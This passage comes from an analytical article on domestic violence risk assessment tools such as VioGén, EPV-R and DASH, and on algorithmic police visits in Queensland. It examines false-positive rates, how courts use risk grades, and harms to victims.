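The poster also gives a lower ratio, 262, for the case where all 53 women had complained. This keeps the number of notices at 11,000, which assumes that the only additional women to report would be those who later died. A campaign that persuaded more women to report would also bring in many who would not have died, and many of their cases would get the notice, so the ratio might hardly fall.

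The biggest omission is nonlethal violence. In the study of 7,147 complaints, 17% of the women whom VioGén classified as at risk complained again within ten months. At that rate, detaining the 11,000 men for ten months would prevent new incidents against about 1,870 women, or one woman for every six men detained. Most of those incidents would be minor. If a fifth were more serious, as in Madrid, judges would detain about 29 men for each more serious incident prevented.

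The estimate of 29 is rough because the 17% comes from women at every level above the lowest, and women whose cases carry the notice may face more violence or report less of it. Even so, it is far below the homicide ratio of 846. Mass detention would still be wrong, because 28 of the 29 men would be detained for ten months without having been about to commit a serious assault. But one new incident among every six women is a strong reason for extra patrols or phone calls, and the homicide ratio doesn't show it.

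Judges do not have to treat all 11,000 cases alike. A man with the notice who has attacked his wife again since her complaint is far more dangerous than the average man with the notice, and a judge can detain him for the new attack. The calculation is an argument against automatic detention and has little bearing on a case like his.

### What Spanish judges do with a high level

Spanish judges do not seem to detain men because of VioGén's risk level alone. Martínez Garay's team found 104 appeal decisions that dealt with the level. Judges usually granted a restraining order when it was extreme, but they rarely ordered detention, and never on that basis alone. In one Madrid case, judges ordered no protection despite an extreme level, because the man and woman contradicted each other and there was no other evidence.

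The provincial court in Cádiz gives VioGén more weight than most courts do, but it held that a high risk does not always justify prison if a restraining order with an electronic tag can control it. Two decisions in Málaga denied that VioGén has any scientific basis.

These 104 decisions are a tiny and uneven sample. Women made 37,270 requests for protective measures in 2021 alone, and 36 of the decisions came from Cádiz. The sample also leaves out men whose lawyers never appealed.

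The Interior Ministry's guide gives forensic doctors the task of screening out false positives before a judge acts, but this further safeguard is weak because they see too few cases to catch many false positives. In the 117 cases where doctors completed the VioGén form, they reached the same risk level as the police in 45%, a higher one in 34% and a lower one in 21%. Judges mostly request these assessments in difficult cases, so the doctors may have been right to raise the level so often.

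Judges told the team that they seldom suspended fathers' visits with their children before a 2021 law made suspension the normal course, and that they usually did so afterward. In 2022 the Constitutional Court upheld the law but ruled that a judge must still weigh each case. In August 2022 VioGén listed 8,019 active cases of children in a vulnerable situation and 913 of children at risk. The law changed the judges' practice, but it is unknown whether VioGén's notices about these children have influenced judges since.

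### Homicide risk factors in Victoria

Researchers at Swinburne University in Melbourne searched police records for warning signs that could identify future killers. *Can we predict domestic homicide* (McEwan, Spivak and colleagues, 2026) reported that more than 99% of people with the best-known risk factors did not go on to kill or nearly kill a family member. Judges might have more reason to detain a man if a few such factors could predict homicide.

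In *Why accurate assessment of family violence homicide risk is not possible*, Spivak and McEwan (2025) tested whether officers' answers to a 39-question form predicted charges for homicide, attempted homicide or causing serious injury with gross violence. They followed everyone involved in all 38,454 family violence reports that Victoria Police recorded between September 2019 and March 2020 for a year, and found 55 such cases. They did not examine how officers used the answers.

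The lawyers' magazine LSJ, which reprinted the 2026 article, gives figures for two of the factors, from which the number of attackers follows.

| Group | People or reports | Fatal or near-fatal attacks within a year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 38,454 | 55 | 0.14% |
| Earlier threats of serious harm or death | 7,337 | about 12 | 0.16% |
| Jealous and controlling behaviour | 12,123 | about 16 | 0.13% |

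Readers can learn very little about the risk factors from the headline figure of 99%, because such attacks are rare. Even if all 55 attackers had made threats, more than 99% of the people who made threats would still not have attacked anyone.

More surprisingly, the table shows that people who had made threats were barely more likely than average to attack, and that jealous and controlling people were slightly less likely. Rarity does not explain why these two answers hardly separated attackers from the rest. With only 12 and 16 attackers in the two groups, chance could hide a real difference. Officers may also have failed to ask, or victims may not have told them, which would blur any difference.

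A statistical model that combined 12 factors did somewhat better, with an AUC of 0.67. At one cut-off it identified 85% of the attackers, but 99.8% of the people it flagged were false positives, and it must have flagged about half of all reports or more. At a stricter cut-off it identified only 25% of the attackers, and 99.7% of the people flagged were still false positives, so a court that detained everyone flagged would detain more than 300 people for each attacker.

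Assault during pregnancy was the only independent predictor, and it nearly tripled the odds. Spivak and McEwan put the increase in absolute probability at about one in a hundred million, which must be a mistake or refer to a very unusual baseline. Tripling the average odds would raise the probability from 0.14% to about 0.4%, which is still small but high enough to justify a phone call.

The researchers conclude that existing homicide risk tools do not meaningfully assess that risk, which goes beyond what they tested. They did not use the Danger Assessment or any other complete tool, and the reports they studied cover violence between all relatives, while the risk factors come from research on partners. Police and courts may also have prevented some attacks by the most dangerous people. The researchers' narrower claim, that screening for these factors can't justify highly restrictive measures,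 is much better supported.

McEwan and colleagues accept in LSJ that immediate safety sometimes requires detention. Spivak and McEwan suggest that police focus on severe family violence in general, which they can predict better, and look for signs of an imminent threat. They warn that those signs may be just as common among people who never attack.

### The Basque EPV-R scale

AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country* describes EPV-R, the weighted questionnaire that the Basque police (the Ertzaintza) use. Its designers created the first version in 2005, police have used it since January 2007, and the revised version dates from 2010. EPV-R has 20 items and a maximum score of 48 points. Some items are worth one point, and those with more predictive value are worth up to three. Officers must complete at least 12 items, including six of the more predictive ones.

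A score above 24 means severe risk, above 18 high and above 10 medium. According to the article, a score below 9 means low risk, which leaves scores of 9 and 10 without a level.

The first item adds one point if the man or the woman is foreign. Oskar Fernandez, the chief inspector who developed the police platform, explained that this means someone from a non-Western culture, so a French person would not count. There seems to be no list of countries, so officers decide for themselves who counts. They also rate the man's jealousy from 0 to 3. Fernandez said that jealousy is sometimes so obvious that nobody needs to be a psychologist to see it.

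If an officer considers a man culturally foreign, the score can rise by one point out of 48, which is enough to move a case from 18 to 19 and so from medium to high. Two men who have behaved identically can therefore get different levels. If the higher level brings the woman more police protection, she may well benefit. VioGén ignores country of birth, which may leave some women born abroad with too little protection. If a judge uses the higher level to restrict the man, however, the restriction is based partly on an officer's opinion of his background.

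As in VioGén, officers may raise the risk level but not lower it. Fernandez said that they normally raise it, whereas Spanish officers reportedly leave it unchanged. The police don't count these changes, so nobody can check his impression or find out whether the extra caution helped.

The scale's main fault may be that it rates too few cases as high-risk. A preliminary 2022 study found that it gave low scores to 53% of cases already classed as severe. At a cut-off of 10, it missed more than half of the severe cases.

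Julián García, who contributed to that study, was an examining judge in the Basque Country for 14 years. He received an EPV-R grade with every gender violence case but little explanation of how the police had reached it. In one case, a man watched a woman from a bench in front of her home and rang her bell at night, until she and her daughter needed mental health treatment. EPV-R rated the risk low, probably because it weights weapons and physical violence heavily. García considered the risk high and granted a protection order.

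The judge had enough evidence to disagree with the grade. In less clear cases, he said, judges have to decide within an hour and may be more tempted to follow a grade. Ujue Agudo, a psychologist who runs experiments on how people use such systems, told AlgorithmWatch that a wrong answer from an algorithm makes people doubt themselves and often change their judgement. Her participants were not judges deciding real cases, so the Basque evidence is one judge's account.

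Outside the Basque Country, the Spanish Justice Ministry recommended EPV-R from 2011 until 2020 to forensic doctors who assessed risk for judges, Martínez Garay explains. The doctors were supposed to combine it with their own clinical opinion, but they seldom had the chance. In the regions where the ministry runs the service, they produced only 284 reports under the protocol in 2016, covering fewer than 1% of requests for protection orders.

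Fernandez counts the scale as a success because nobody has killed a woman under Ertzaintza protection since 2011. The Basque women's institute recorded 20 women killed between 2011 and 2020, but its figures do not show which of them had protection.

### Referring children and lowering grades

English police sometimes take intrusive action before they have any score. Black and Lumsden (2020), in *Precautionary policing and dispositives of risk in a police force control room*, observed call handlers, dispatchers and response officers in one force. They found that staff treated uncertainty itself as a reason to act, and relied on forms and procedures for protection, since these would justify their decisions afterwards.

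The force required staff to grade every domestic call as immediate or priority, and every response led to a DASH assessment. According to Research in Practice's summary of the study, officers then referred cases to children's social care whenever they had any doubt about a child. Many disagreed with the blanket rule, and some became less careful with the form as a result. Police Professional's *Policing domestic violence* (2017), an earlier summary of Lumsden's research, also warned that a culture of avoiding risk could undermine tools like DASH.

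By contrast, police inspectors found in 2017 that some forces lowered high-risk cases to medium to ease the load on multi-agency meetings. They also found call handlers who had downgraded incidents to justify a slower response, and forces that played down victims' complex needs in medium-risk cases.

Both findings can be true, even of the same force. A high grade creates work for the police and their partners at the next meeting, while a referral to children's social care passes the work and the blame to someone else. An overworked officer therefore has a reason to lower the grade but still refer the children, and the family might face a social worker's inquiry without getting the help reserved for high-risk victims.

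How often this happens is unknown. Councils in England received referrals for more than 650,000 children in 2022, about three in ten of them from the police, but these referrals covered every kind of concern. Black and Lumsden studied a single force and did not count how many referrals were unnecessary. A referral that leads to no further action isn't necessarily a mistake, because the police officer can't know in advance what a social worker will find.

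### Police visits in Queensland and New South Wales

After a delay, Queensland police ran a trial in which officers visited men whom software had ranked as high risk. The Strategist's *AI and policing* (2022) reports that the men already had at least three domestic violence orders against them and that police considered them likely to do serious harm. The software searched police records to choose which of these men officers should visit. The police said they wanted to "arrest no one" and hoped that a man would listen better between incidents than during one.

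The police told The Strategist that the visits had not provoked violence. They cited a 56% fall in incidents in one group of offenders with 1,156 possible victims. The article calls this compelling evidence, but that is too generous because it mentions no comparison group. Police choose men for such a list after an unusually bad period, and many would have calmed down, separated or gone to prison without a visit. A woman whose husband blamed her for the visit might also stop calling the police, which would lower the number of recorded incidents even if the violence continued.

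The Strategist argues that visiting the wrong man does little harm because every man on the list is a known repeat offender. This answers the worry about innocent suspects fairly well, but it doesn't address what happens to the woman in the house after the officers leave.

A better trial would take men with similar rankings, choose at random which ones to visit, and have someone other than the police ask the women privately what happened afterwards.

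In *Nadel and Queensland Police Service* (30 June 2026), the Office of the Information Commissioner Queensland allowed police to withhold parts of an evaluation of their "High-Risk High Harm Dashboard" and of a report on the 2020 and 2021 pilots. The office found that the withheld parts of the dashboard evaluation were not a report on the programme's success, so any results in that evaluation must be in the part that police released.

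The applicant had also asked how many decision trees were in the domestic violence model, a random forest, which is a machine-learning method that combines the predictions of many such trees. He also wanted a list of the features it used and any tests of whether people could understand its results. Police said they had no such documents, and the office accepted this. Four years earlier, The Strategist had praised the police for building the software themselves because this would make it more transparent.

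The decision describes another tool, THReT, as one that police use to calculate risk. It does not establish whether the domestic violence model is still running. The applicant argued that THReT was discriminatory, but the office did not rule on that because it has no power to do so.

Discrimination was also the main complaint about visits in New South Wales. Lyria Bennett Moses, a law professor there, said that a similar policy of knocking on doors had led police to target Indigenous youths, Happy Mag reported. She was warning about how the approach could go wrong in Queensland, where a model trained on police records would learn from officers' past decisions about whom to stop and charge. New South Wales police have since considered using algorithms to find high-harm domestic violence offenders early, according to Policing Insight's *ANZSEBP Conference*.

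### Harm to victims

Officials have put some women in danger by telling their abusers where they live. The Office of the Information Commissioner Queensland examined how police had given victims' addresses to offenders (*Review finds the Queensland Police Service did not take reasonable steps*, 2025). A senior officer had told a parliamentary committee that the addresses were in court documents. According to AAP, the commissioner said the disclosures were unintentional but risked further physical and psychological harm. Police had been working to fix the problem since August 2024, and she did not issue a compliance notice.

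A risk score did not cause these breaches, but each order or direction means someone must hand the man papers, which creates another chance to make the same mistake.

Women can also lose control over who knows about the abuse. A victim-support worker in Valencia told Martínez Garay's team that women do not always say when a man has attacked them again, but that staff can see it in VioGén if another office has recorded it. She saw this as a great advantage, and it also spares women from repeating painful stories, but a woman who had chosen not to tell staff about an attack might not want them to see the record.

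In England, a disclosure scheme lets people ask the police whether a partner has a history of abuse, and women may come under pressure to use it. Research in Practice describes interviews with 32 officers from 14 forces, who said that many women applied because children's social care had prompted or pressed them to. One officer called this pressure "the bane of my life". Once a mother knows about the danger, social workers may hold her responsible if she stays. This evidence comes from the police, who have their own quarrels with social services, but it describes what had already happened rather than a prediction.

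The most serious fear is that a mother will lose her children because she reported violence. None of the studies described here counts children removed after a high partner violence score, but the fear could do harm even if removals are rare. In West Yorkshire, police must refer the family after a high DASH grade, so a mother who knows the rule has a reason to answer "no" to an officer's questions. Such rules could therefore lower the scores of some of the women in most danger, without any sign on the form that the scores are too low.

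Retaliation is equally plausible and equally hard to measure. A man may retaliate against his wife after a police visit because he assumes that she called them, even if an automated system flagged him. Queensland police said that no retaliation occurred, but they relied on reports that a retaliating man would try to prevent.

### The case for acting early

Women also suffer when professionals do too little. *Harm in the name of safety*, a report on experiences with Victoria Police, describes officers who arrived late, skipped welfare checks and did not follow up breaches of orders. More intrusive policing would often have been better for these women.

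The Cambridge Centre for Evidence-Based Policing studied 36,228 domestic violence offenders in Western Australia between 2010 and 2015 and found that 707 of them, or 2%, caused more than half of the harm. It measured harm by the prison time associated with each crime. If police could identify these offenders early, a small number of visits, electronic tags and arrests might prevent a great deal of violence.

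Identifying the worst offenders early is harder than ranking them in hindsight, when a few very serious crimes will always put some men at the top. The same study found that most couples saw no escalation and that murder rarely followed when violence did escalate, so a man's early incidents may give little warning. It did find a higher risk of murder after an offender had threatened suicide, a warning sign that also stood out in the Spanish homicide research.

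The Manchester study of criminal charges is the best evidence that forceful action reduces violence. Charges are far more intrusive than a safety plan, but they avoid much of the problem with the 846 detentions. Police bring them on evidence that a man has already committed a crime, and he can contest that evidence in court, which he can't do with a prediction.
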